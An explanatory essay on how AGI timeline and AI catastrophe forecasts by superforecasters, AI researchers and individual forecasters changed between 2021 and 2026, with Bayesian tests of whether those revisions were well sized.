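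Expecting faster technological progress than the superforecasters did also did not always make forecasts more accurate. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. These errors make the AI experts' better results on four related AI questions weaker evidence of general forecasting skill. They don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, because different experts answered the climate questions.

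Early results are also likely to look bad for sceptics even if they are right in the long run, because an event that happens sooner than expected counts against a cautious forecast immediately, while a forecast that was too bold can fail only after its date has passed. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%, but that question can't count against the experts until 2030. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts roughly every month. Regular forecasts should make it easier to see whether experts correct their errors as AI develops.

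More fundamentally, none of the four AI outcomes tested whether AI would seek power, whether people could control it or whether anyone would survive a conflict with it. The 2023 participants had considered similar evidence when they estimated the risk if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12%, hardly different from the original 0.1%, and the median concerned participant's was 20%, slightly below that group's original estimate.

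## How far AGI timelines moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed tournament participants again after GPT-4, most kept their forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive changed much more. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and between early 2022 and early 2024 several well-known median forecasts for AGI moved earlier by ten years or more.

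The dates in the table are medians. Cotra published her own forecasts. Metaculus is a public website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part, and Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at the main AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar in 2022 | About 2050 (2020) | 2040 (August 2022) |
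| Metaculus | One AI system that passes several tests, including a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car | Mid-2050s (early 2022) | About 2040 (end of 2022), early 2030s (mid-2023) |
| Samotsvety | AI that can pass for a well-informed person under hostile questioning | 32% by 2042 (September 2022) | About 50% by the early 2040s (January 2023) |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 (summer 2022) | 2047 (autumn 2023) |
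| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164 (summer 2022) | 2116 (autumn 2023) |

Cotra revised her forecast before ChatGPT came out. Most of the Metaculus forecasters' 2022 shift also came before ChatGPT and followed a series of large models from Google and DeepMind that spring.

### Changes of wording and respondents

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better than people, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. That gap is about five times the 13-year change in forecasts between this survey and the previous one. The change is still informative because the wording stayed the same, but the sample also grew from 738 respondents at two conferences to 2,778 at six venues.

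When groups forecast different questions, comparing their answers can make timelines appear to have moved more than they did. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts published in 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The Metaculus figure moved by about two years, from 2031 at the end of 2024 to a median of February 2033 on 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026). Comparing the 2024 Metaculus figure with the panel's 2026 figure would instead suggest that timelines had lengthened by almost twenty years.

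In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers misreported how far Kokotajlo's AGI forecast had moved. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had described a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. The group considered that the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. After the group released a new model at the end of December 2025, the newspapers compared its output with 2027. They also reported the website's default settings as Kokotajlo's view, although the settings were Lifland's, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

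The AI Futures Project has also changed its definitions. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that forecasters allowed for political slowdowns, but the group admits that they had hardly thought about it and that some had assumed the opposite. A forecaster who had allowed for slowdowns would give an earlier date under the new rule without learning anything new about AI.

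### What moved the dates

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first four were changes in how she pictured the problem. She decided that AI would count as transformative if it could automate most AI research, and that developers might be able to train such AI on short tasks alone. She gave more weight to the possibility that a much larger language model would be enough. She also accounted for useful AI attracting more investment and speeding up research.

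Her fifth and sixth items were observations that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had kept improving as developers used more computing power, and that AI had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters predicted. She was unsure how much weight to give the benchmark results because she had not followed particular abilities closely. The last item corrected her assumption about the price of computing power, which had been nearly ten times cheaper in 2020 than she thought. She had expected prices to take about eight years to fall that much.

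She also had reasons to predict later dates, including that companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected. ChatGPT made that reason look weak within four months.

Cotra has since found that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she made predictions for that year, and by early March she called the ones about software engineering "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). That summer she revisited her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that she at first thought events had clearly refuted it, then found the case more ambiguous. She underestimated both software progress and revenue, but these errors don't establish a new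 date for AGI.

Lifland's 2021 median of 2060 roughly followed Holden Karnofsky's, and he also assumed that people who work on AI safety tend to have overly short timelines. In July 2022 he moved his median to 2050 because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", the mathematics and general-knowledge tests on which progress also surprised the tournament participants. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suggests GPT-4 and further thought about Cotra's revision as reasons.

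The AI Impacts and Metaculus medians have no agreed set of reasons behind them. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 influenced answers to the 2023 survey, but we can't use it to distinguish the effects of better AI from those of much more public attention.

None of these revisions started from a stated historical base rate. Karnofsky had considered Davidson's 2021 report along with other evidence, so the history of technology had some indirect influence on Lifland's 2060 estimate. Cotra used what she called "simple priors" only for the case where most of her models were wrong, and this affected the distant part of her distribution more than the median. Kokotajlo's records contain no such prior. Readers can therefore check whether these forecasters moved sensibly from their own previous numbers, but not whether they moved the right distance from the historical record.

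### The AI Futures Project's dates, 2021 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer the longest detailed series of forecasts. For most of it, AGI means AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland: scores on MATH and MMLU |
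| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a new model, and research engineering scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the finished model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
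| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A replacement model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Longer coding tasks completed, and better coding agents |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed Kokotajlo's AGI forecast. He had already moved it from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, and he later wrote that events since then had mostly gone as he expected. In April 2026 his median was back at 2029, where it had been in August 2021.

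The April 2026 revision was only partly due to faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a coding task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it could replace all of a company's programmers. He cut it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The AI Futures Project also mentions the success of Claude Code, a programming agent whose annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

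By August, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027. This check is useful because the predictions were specific and made in advance, though it assumes that the rest of the scenario describes the right path.

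The largest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. They now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

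### Revising in the same direction again and again

As in the 2023 study, a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move a probability in a known direction. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance can think an upcoming test result is equally likely to lower their estimate to 10% or raise it to 30%. If they are confident that the result will raise it to 30%, their estimate should already be 30%.

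This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but a median date can drift in a predictable direction. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year will always have a median about six and a half years away, so every year without AGI moves their date a year later. The Metaculus median was 2031 at the end of 2024 and February 2033 in September 2026, which fits this pattern because both dates were six to seven years away at the time.

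The rule also allows more revisions in one direction than the other, because it concerns their average size. A forecaster who learns only that AGI has not yet arrived will slightly lower their probability of AGI by 2036 every year. The small chance that AGI arrives, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances these reductions. So a long run of small revisions in one direction is compatible with good forecasting, while a run of large ones is harder to explain.

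Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times from 2018 to 2022, then later three times, then earlier at least twice in 2026. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of Kokotajlo's moves, a series with so few reversals would occur about one time in seven, so the pattern is mildly suspicious at most. The count leaves out an apparent six-month delay in late 2025, when he changed his estimate from "end of 2029" to "around 2030", which the group plots as the middle of 2030.

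Forecasters can revise their timelines in the same direction several times because new evidence keeps supporting the change, or because they accept a large change gradually. In 2022, Cotra described feeling pressure to limit her revision, because a bigger one would make people think worse of her earlier judgement and keeping some of her old view might protect her reputation. But she also felt pressure to move to earlier dates, since most of her friends expected AGI soon and her critics nearly always said her dates were too late.

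### Testing the size of the revisions

In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for whether someone changes their mind too much or too little. It uses p(1 − p) as a measure of uncertainty, where p is the probability of a fixed event. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, then on average over many forecasts,

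expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p).

For a series of forecasts that starts at p₀ and ends at p_T, the fall in uncertainty is p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T). Once the outcome is known, the last term is zero. If forecasts start at 20%, for example, their squared changes should add up to 0.16 on average by then. A higher average means the forecasts moved too much, and a lower average means they moved too little.

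A consistent forecaster never expects new evidence to increase their uncertainty on average, though it can in a particular case. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about coding automation, a member of the group replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily go up.

Lifland's forecasts can illustrate the calculation for AGI by 2036. He gave probabilities only for the first two rows, and the first, "more than 10%", was for transformative AI. The other probabilities are rough conversions from his medians, so a median of 2035 becomes about 50%.

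| Forecast made | AGI by 2036 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | |
| July 2022 | 20% | 0.0100 |
| January 2024 | 45% | 0.0625 |
| Mid-2024 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| December 2024 | 60% | 0.0100 |
| April 2025 | 65% | 0.0025 |
| July 2025 | 58% | 0.0049 |
| November 2025 | 50% | 0.0064 |

The squared changes in Lifland's forecast add up to 0.10. His uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), rose by 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25. His movement therefore exceeded his reduction in uncertainty by 0.10 − (−0.16) = 0.26. For consistent forecasters, this difference is zero on average.

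A revision from p to q adds (q − p)(1 − 2p) to the excess. The first two revisions, which took him from 10% to 45%, contribute 0.23 of the 0.26. His changes of direction in 2024 and 2025 have little effect because 1 − 2p is small when the probability is near 50%, so different guesses for those rows would hardly change the result.

People look at Lifland's series because it moved so far, so its movement alone doesn't show that he overreacted. Five consistent forecasters might each start at 10% on a different question, after which one rises to 50% and the other four fall to zero. The first has an excess of 0.32 and each of the others has −0.08, so the total is zero. Someone who looked only at the first forecaster would wrongly conclude that they had moved too much.

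A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. Lifland's rise is therefore some evidence that his first figure was too low, but an event with a one in five chance is not very surprising. Adding forecasts from Cotra, Samotsvety and a few hundred Metaculus users would not strengthen the case much, because they were all responding to the same few AI systems. A proper test needs many unrelated questions, preferably ones whose answers are known.

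The test also does not distinguish a bad starting point from a bad reaction to new evidence. An excess like Lifland's could arise because he gave too much weight to GPT-4, or because he had given too little to GPT-3 in 2021.

### Surprising models or a neglected trend?

The best evidence that forecasters were surprised is a forecast they wrote down beforehand. The tournament participants predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and AI beat their predictions. They could not have worked out those scores from a trend in computing power, so the results gave them new information. Lifland's first revision in 2022 therefore looks justified. It was also moderate, raising his probability for 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%.

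The AI Impacts surveys fit better with the explanation that researchers had neglected a trend. The median date for machines that do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 had appeared in between. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. By 2020 researchers had published measurements showing that language models improved steadily with more computing power, and GPT-4 continued that trend. Kokotajlo had reasoned from such trends since 2020, and he had to move his median by only two years in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Cotra had discounted published evidence that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed.

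A steady trend should produce steady revisions, but researchers' forecasts stayed almost unchanged for six years and then jumped when AI became a popular product. This suggests that many researchers had not thought much about the question before, and for them most of the 2023 revision was probably overdue. However, it is easy to say in hindsight which trend people should have followed. Someone who extended the curve for GPT-3 in 2021 could have been wrong, and nobody yet knows whether Kokotajlo's date for AGI is any better than the survey's.

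Something similar happened more quickly in 2025 and 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 people in the AI industry were pessimistic about agents, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought they needed another decade. Two months later, Karpathy compared new coding agents to a magnitude-nine earthquake in his profession. Over the same period, Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at the rate it had followed since September 2024, and GPT-5, which many people regarded as a failure in August 2025, was on that trend.

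Wiblin suggests that AI progress may not have been surprising, only people's reaction to it. This is slightly overstated, because the index shows how fast AI is improving on tests but not when it becomes reliable enough to use for a whole project. Programmers discovered that it had become reliable enough by trying it in December 2025. Even so, the forecasters who moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026 were partly responding to the general mood. The AI Futures Project had firmer reasons than most for its later dates, because Lifland had found errors in the old model.

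Wiblin also gives reasons to limit the 2026 revisions to timelines. METR's measure covers clearly specified coding tasks, where developers can automatically check an AI system's work and train it on the result. People who already know a piece of software might finish the tasks much faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison. And a system that succeeds at half its tasks may fail at a third of them however often it tries. So a doubling time of four months is good evidence of faster progress in coding, but weaker evidence about how soon AI can run a research laboratory.

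The November 2026 revision is the clearest case of an update after a surprise whose size had been measured. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive model-based one, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November at less than 4%. The group then updated by explicit calculation, which is unusual. It kept only the runs of its model with that much speed-up in November, and the median date in those runs for the automation of research was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, but it relies on the few matching runs of a model that had just performed badly. The date was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

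In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of the people who revised their timelines after METR's report were "fixing their failure to update previously". AI companies had been describing their faster internal progress for months. His criticism is partly fair, although outside confirmation is stronger evidence than a company's claims about its own products. He agrees that timelines should shorten but worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

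Kokotajlo's revision was modest, since in August he already gave that milestone an even chance before 2029. Lifland's was much larger. In August he gave only a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by June 2027, but by November he thought it likely that AI would automate research, a harder task, before the end of 2027. METR said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2, which was not unlikely under the model. Lifland and his colleagues also cite other evidence, but METR's report was the largest single influence, and such a wide range is weak evidence for so large a revision in three months.

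## What likelihood ratios the published forecasts imply

Measured by the change in odds, the superforecasters revised their forecast more than Lifland revised his. The odds they gave to extinction by 2100 rose 4.5-fold when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, though the probability rose by less than one percentage point. The odds Lifland gave to AGI by 2036 rose 3.3-fold between July 2022 and January 2024, as his probability rose by about 25 percentage points.

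The likelihood ratio implied by a revision is

implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds.

Going from 4% to 8%, for example, raises the odds from 0.042 to 0.087, a ratio of 2.1. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the same change in bits, where one bit doubles the odds and a negative number lowers them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) follows a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a ratio between 1/3 and 3 is weak evidence, one above 3 is moderate and one above 10 is strong.

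Any two probabilities imply a likelihood ratio, but it measures the strength of evidence only if both come from the same forecaster and describe the same event, with the same definition and deadline. The first probability must also leave out the evidence that led to the second. Few published pairs meet all these conditions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its expert panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median is 2% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

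| Probabilities compared | Implied ratio | Bits | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, Davidson: calendar-year trials (4%), research trials (8%) | 2.1 | 1.1 | Definition of a trial |
| AGI by 2036, Davidson: calendar-year trials (4%), compute trials (15%) | 4.2 | 2.1 | Definition of a trial, plus biological comparisons |
| AGI by 2036, Davidson: overall (8.0%), if there is no AGI by 2025 (4.6%) | 0.55 | −0.9 | Time passed |
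| Transformative AI by 2036, Cotra: 2020 (15%), 2022 (35%) | 3.1 | 1.6 | Evidence, assumptions and a lower bar |
| Machines do every task by 2047, AI researchers: 2022 (about 35%), 2023 (50%) | 1.8 | 0.9 | Evidence and the people surveyed |
| Existential catastrophe within a century, Ord: natural causes (1 in 10,000), AI (1 in 10) | 1,100 | 10.1 | The hazard |
| Extinction from AI by 2100: superforecasters (0.38%), AI experts (3%) | 8.1 | 3.0 | The forecasters |
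| Extinction by 2100, superforecasters: no assumption (0.225%), AGI by 2070 (1%) | 4.5 | 2.2 | A hypothetical event, and the wording |
| Extinction by 2100, AI experts: no assumption (2%), AGI by 2070 (6%) | 3.1 | 1.6 | A hypothetical event, and the wording |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, expert panel: slow progress (2%), rapid progress (10%) | 5.4 | 2.4 | One hypothetical scenario for another |

### Changes of model and changes of hazard

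Davidson got his factors of 2.1 and 4.2 by redefining a trial, so they don't measure evidence. The only evidence he weighs is the absence of AGI by 2020, which had a probability of 82% with calendar-year trials and 65% with research trials. That absence therefore favours the lower, calendar-year forecast by a ratio of 1.3.

Ord's factor of 1,100 compares his estimate of the risk from natural hazards with his estimate of the risk from AI. Both estimates could be right at once, so they are not a prior and a posterior for the same event.

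A prior for AI itself gives a very different ratio. Freitas-Groff's reference classes give average probabilities of 0.03% to 4% for extinction caused by AGI by 2070. Reaching Ord's 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 370 from the bottom of that range and 2.7 from the top. Even this comparison is loose, because Ord's estimate has a later deadline and includes outcomes other than extinction. Freitas-Groff encourages readers to adjust his priors intuitively and doesn't recommend treating them as final.

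The wide range supports an objection in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues that existential risk from AI has no reference class and that analysts can only choose one by intuition. Calculating an implied ratio doesn't resolve this objection. Forecasters can use the ratio to see how much evidence they need once they have chosen a prior, but here the choice of prior changes the ratio nearly 140-fold.

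### Why a gap between groups is ambiguous

The AI experts' odds of extinction were 8.1 times the superforecasters'. This gap could come from different starting probabilities or from different likelihood ratios for the evidence. If both groups started at 0.1%, the superforecasters would have reached 0.38% with a likelihood ratio of 3.8, and the experts would have reached 3% with a ratio of 31. The groups would have reached the same final forecasts if the superforecasters had started at 0.1%, the experts had started at 0.8%, and both had given the evidence a ratio of 3.8.

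To resolve the disagreement, the groups should discuss how to interpret the evidence if their likelihood ratios differ, and which base rate to start from if their starting points differ. The 2023 study of sceptics and people concerned about AI suggests that starting points explain at least part of the gap, since the two sides used different reference classes.

The ratio between the two groups' odds also shrinks as the deadline gets later. The experts' odds of extinction from AI by 2030 were 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

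Asking both groups to assume the same event is a better way to compare how they respond to evidence. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' odds of extinction rose by a factor of 4.5 and the AI experts' odds by a factor of 3.1. This suggests the experts' higher forecasts did not come from reacting more strongly to AGI.

But the two questions had different wording. The tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The later survey, as Hadshar notes, asked only for the probability of "human extinction" if AGI had arrived. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields. These match the answers superforecasters and AI experts gave after assuming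 AGI. Anyone who read the later question literally, as covering all causes, may therefore have hardly changed their forecast. If most participants read it that way, the true ratios could be close to 1.

The 2026 panel's factor of 5.4 needs a different correction, because it compares two hypothetical scenarios. Someone who learns that progress is rapid starts from an average of the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each scenario seemed, rather than from the 2% for slow progress. If an expert considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, their overall probability of catastrophe is 4%. Learning that progress is rapid raises it to 10%, a ratio of 2.7, and learning that it is slow lowers it to 2%, a ratio of 0.49. The 5.4 is the first ratio divided by the second. An expert who already thought rapid progress more likely should raise their forecast by less when it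 happens.

### Removing the effect of time

To separate new evidence from the passing of time in a revised timeline, let F be the original probability of AGI by the deadline, and let e be the part of F that fell before the date of the revision. If AGI has not arrived, time alone multiplies the odds by 1 − e/F. The ratio for the remaining evidence is therefore

(posterior odds / prior odds) / (1 − e/F).

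Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If this means the end of 2027, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then both times. The implied likelihood ratio is 1, the same as if he had learned nothing relevant in those two years, which included the release of GPT-4.

Suppose that in 2022 he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it had not arrived already. A median arrival date five years away then implies a 24% chance of AGI before 2025. AGI did not arrive by then, which alone should have lowered his 50% forecast to 34%. To stay at 50%, he needed other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, calculated as 1/(1 − 0.24/0.50).

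If he had instead given 2023 and 2024 a combined chance of only 5%, those years passing without AGI would have lowered his forecast only to 47%, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.1. So his unchanged median could reflect almost no update or nearly a full bit of evidence for early AGI, depending on how his original forecast spread probability across the years.

The shape of the distribution matters even more for the surveys in which AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. With a constant yearly chance, the 2022 survey's median implies a 37% chance by 2047, or 35% after a year without success. Moving from 35% to the new survey's 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years would give a 19% chance by 2047, and the ratio would be 4.2. The same 13-year shift in the median can therefore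 be weak or moderate evidence on Jeffreys's scale, depending on the shape.

A median can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote it. The expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel gave that an 80% chance, so its forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Using 50% instead would overstate the odds by a factor of 1.5, nearly as much as the change between the two researcher surveys when calculated with a constant yearly chance of AGI.

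### Group medians and rounding

A group's median can change because different members answered, even if no one changed their mind. Only some of the tournament's superforecasters answered the later survey, so comparing the full group's 0.38% with the survey's 1% would give an implied ratio of 2.6 instead of 4.5. The same mistake for the AI experts would give 2.1 instead of 3.1.

The expert panel avoids this problem because it follows the same people. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Across all participants, 15% raised their estimate by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A small average change can therefore hide large revisions in both directions, and a likelihood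 ratio calculated from two group figures describes few of the group's members.

Rounding a forecast has little effect on the implied likelihood ratio near 50% but can have a large effect at small probabilities. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest percent, "50%" covers odds that differ by a factor of at most 1.04, while "1%" covers probabilities from 0.5% to 1.5%, whose odds differ by a factor of up to 3. Davidson's rounded figures of 4% and 8% are compatible with any likelihood ratio from 1.7 to 2.6, and his unrounded figures of 4.2% and 7.9% give 2.0. Ord's estimates are good only to the nearest factor of ten, so the likelihood ratio of 1,100 they imply could be anywhere from about 100 to 15,000.

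In the 2023 study, the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the concerned group's move from 25% to 20% implies a ratio of 0.75. The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only 8% in bits of log-odds. The 8% figure is uncertain because more than a third of it comes from a change of 0.02 percentage points in the sceptics' median.

### Forecasters who published the ratios themselves

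The blogger Liam Robins is one of the few people to have adjusted a forecast of AI catastrophe with explicit likelihood ratios, which he calls Bayes factors. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) describes how he reached an estimate of 37.5% in 2025 by working through eleven claims about AI. He then applied one factor because past predictions of doom had failed, another because superforecasters gave low estimates, and a third because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The three factors together lowered his estimate to 3.38%.

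The three factors have a product of 0.09. He multiplied the probability by this number, but likelihood ratios apply to odds, and using the odds would have given 5.1%. He later raised his estimate to 8% during a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. Shapira's show notes describe a rise from 3% to 8% as "actually huge", but a rise from 3.38% to 8% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is weak evidence by Jeffreys's convention.

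In August 2026 Robins dropped the three factors and raised his estimate from 3.38% to 17.42%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6.0, or 2.6 bits. New evidence and arguments about the eleven claims had raised his unadjusted estimate from 37.5% to 42.2%, a ratio of only 1.2. The other 2.3 bits came from changing how he combined that estimate with other people's views, as he says. A reader who saw only the two headline numbers might think he had found strong new evidence of danger.

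Robins kept one adjustment, a weighted average that puts 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050. This is equivalent to treating their forecast as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.29. He admits that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives a probability of 4.9%, which implies a ratio of 0.07. He concludes that Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine how far to move towards someone else's forecast.

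Calculating a likelihood ratio from another person's forecast requires knowing how likely they were to give that forecast if the danger is real, and if it isn't, and this information is missing. Carlsmith had the same difficulty when superforecasters assessed his six premises and gave lower numbers than he did. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he reasons that higher numbers would have made him more confident, so lower ones must make him at least somewhat less confident. How much less depends on how strongly he had expected low numbers, which he had not written down beforehand.

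Suppose he had thought superforecasters 90% likely to give low numbers if AI is safe and 80% likely if it is dangerous. Their low numbers would have a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and would lower his estimate from 10% to 9%. If he had thought them only 30% likely to give low numbers in the dangerous case, the ratio would be 1/3 and his estimate would fall to 3.6%. It is much harder to choose fairly between these figures after seeing the results than before.

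Forecasts that assume a particular event has happened solve this problem by recording forecasters' reactions in advance. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and affect society in several hypothetical situations.

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues compared each proposed question with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For at least half the participants on each side, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. The study illustrates this with two examples that include enough information to calculate both likelihoods.

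| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of catastrophe | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.41% | 29.7% |
| Chance of the event if catastrophe is coming | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of the event if it isn't | 20% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio if the event happens | 3.5 | 0.20 |
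| Likelihood ratio if it doesn't | 0.41 | 1.3 |

The first four rows are from the study, and the rest are calculated from them using Bayes' rule. For example, the sceptic's probability of the event if catastrophe is coming is 3.37% × 20% / 1%, or 67%. The two columns describe different events, a warning sign for the sceptic and a reassuring sign for the concerned participant.

A forecaster who publishes such figures for several events can multiply the ratios only if the events are independent once the outcome is known. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which proposes a forecasting method for AI systems, states this condition when it splits the total ratio into one for each factor. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how their events were related, so we can't calculate from their study how participants would react to several at once.

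### Evidence that would justify each factor

Evidence that raises a forecast must have had a probability of at most the prior divided by the posterior, because P(H) is at least P(E) × P(H | E). A rise from 4% to 8% therefore requires evidence that had at most a 50% chance of appearing. The limit is 27% for a rise from 4% to 15%, and 13% for a rise from 0.38% to 3%.

Davidson proposed counting how often scientific fields achieve their central aims. If the count also recorded how fast each field was growing, it would supply both likelihoods and could in principle support his factor of 2.1. That factor would be right if, for example, 42% of the fields that succeeded within a 16-year period had been growing as fast as AI research, compared with 20% of those that failed. His factor of 4.2, which is based on growth in computing power instead of research, would be right if the figures were, for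 example, 42% and 10%.

The researchers' timelines imply a ratio of 1.8. That would be justified if systems as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a 54% chance of appearing by 2023 in a world where machines do every task by 2047, and a 30% chance otherwise. Those probabilities are easy to believe. The narrower forecast implies a ratio of 4.2, which would need something like 84% and 20%. Researchers would then have to think that such systems were unlikely to appear so early unless full automation was fairly close.

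The superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts differ by a factor of 8. That gap could come from a fact that only the experts knew, with perhaps an 80% chance of being true if extinction is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. But the two groups spent months exchanging arguments. If they started from the same prior and shared all their evidence, they must disagree about how likely that evidence is in each case.

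Everyday evidence can have a likelihood ratio of 1,100. A good smoke alarm exceeds it, because it sounds in nearly every house fire and on very few days without one. People know this because they have seen many fires and many more days without fires. Equally strong evidence for an AI catastrophe would be a warning sign that would almost certainly appear if disaster were coming and would appear less than once in 1,100 times if it weren't. Nobody has the records needed to measure such a low rate of false alarms.

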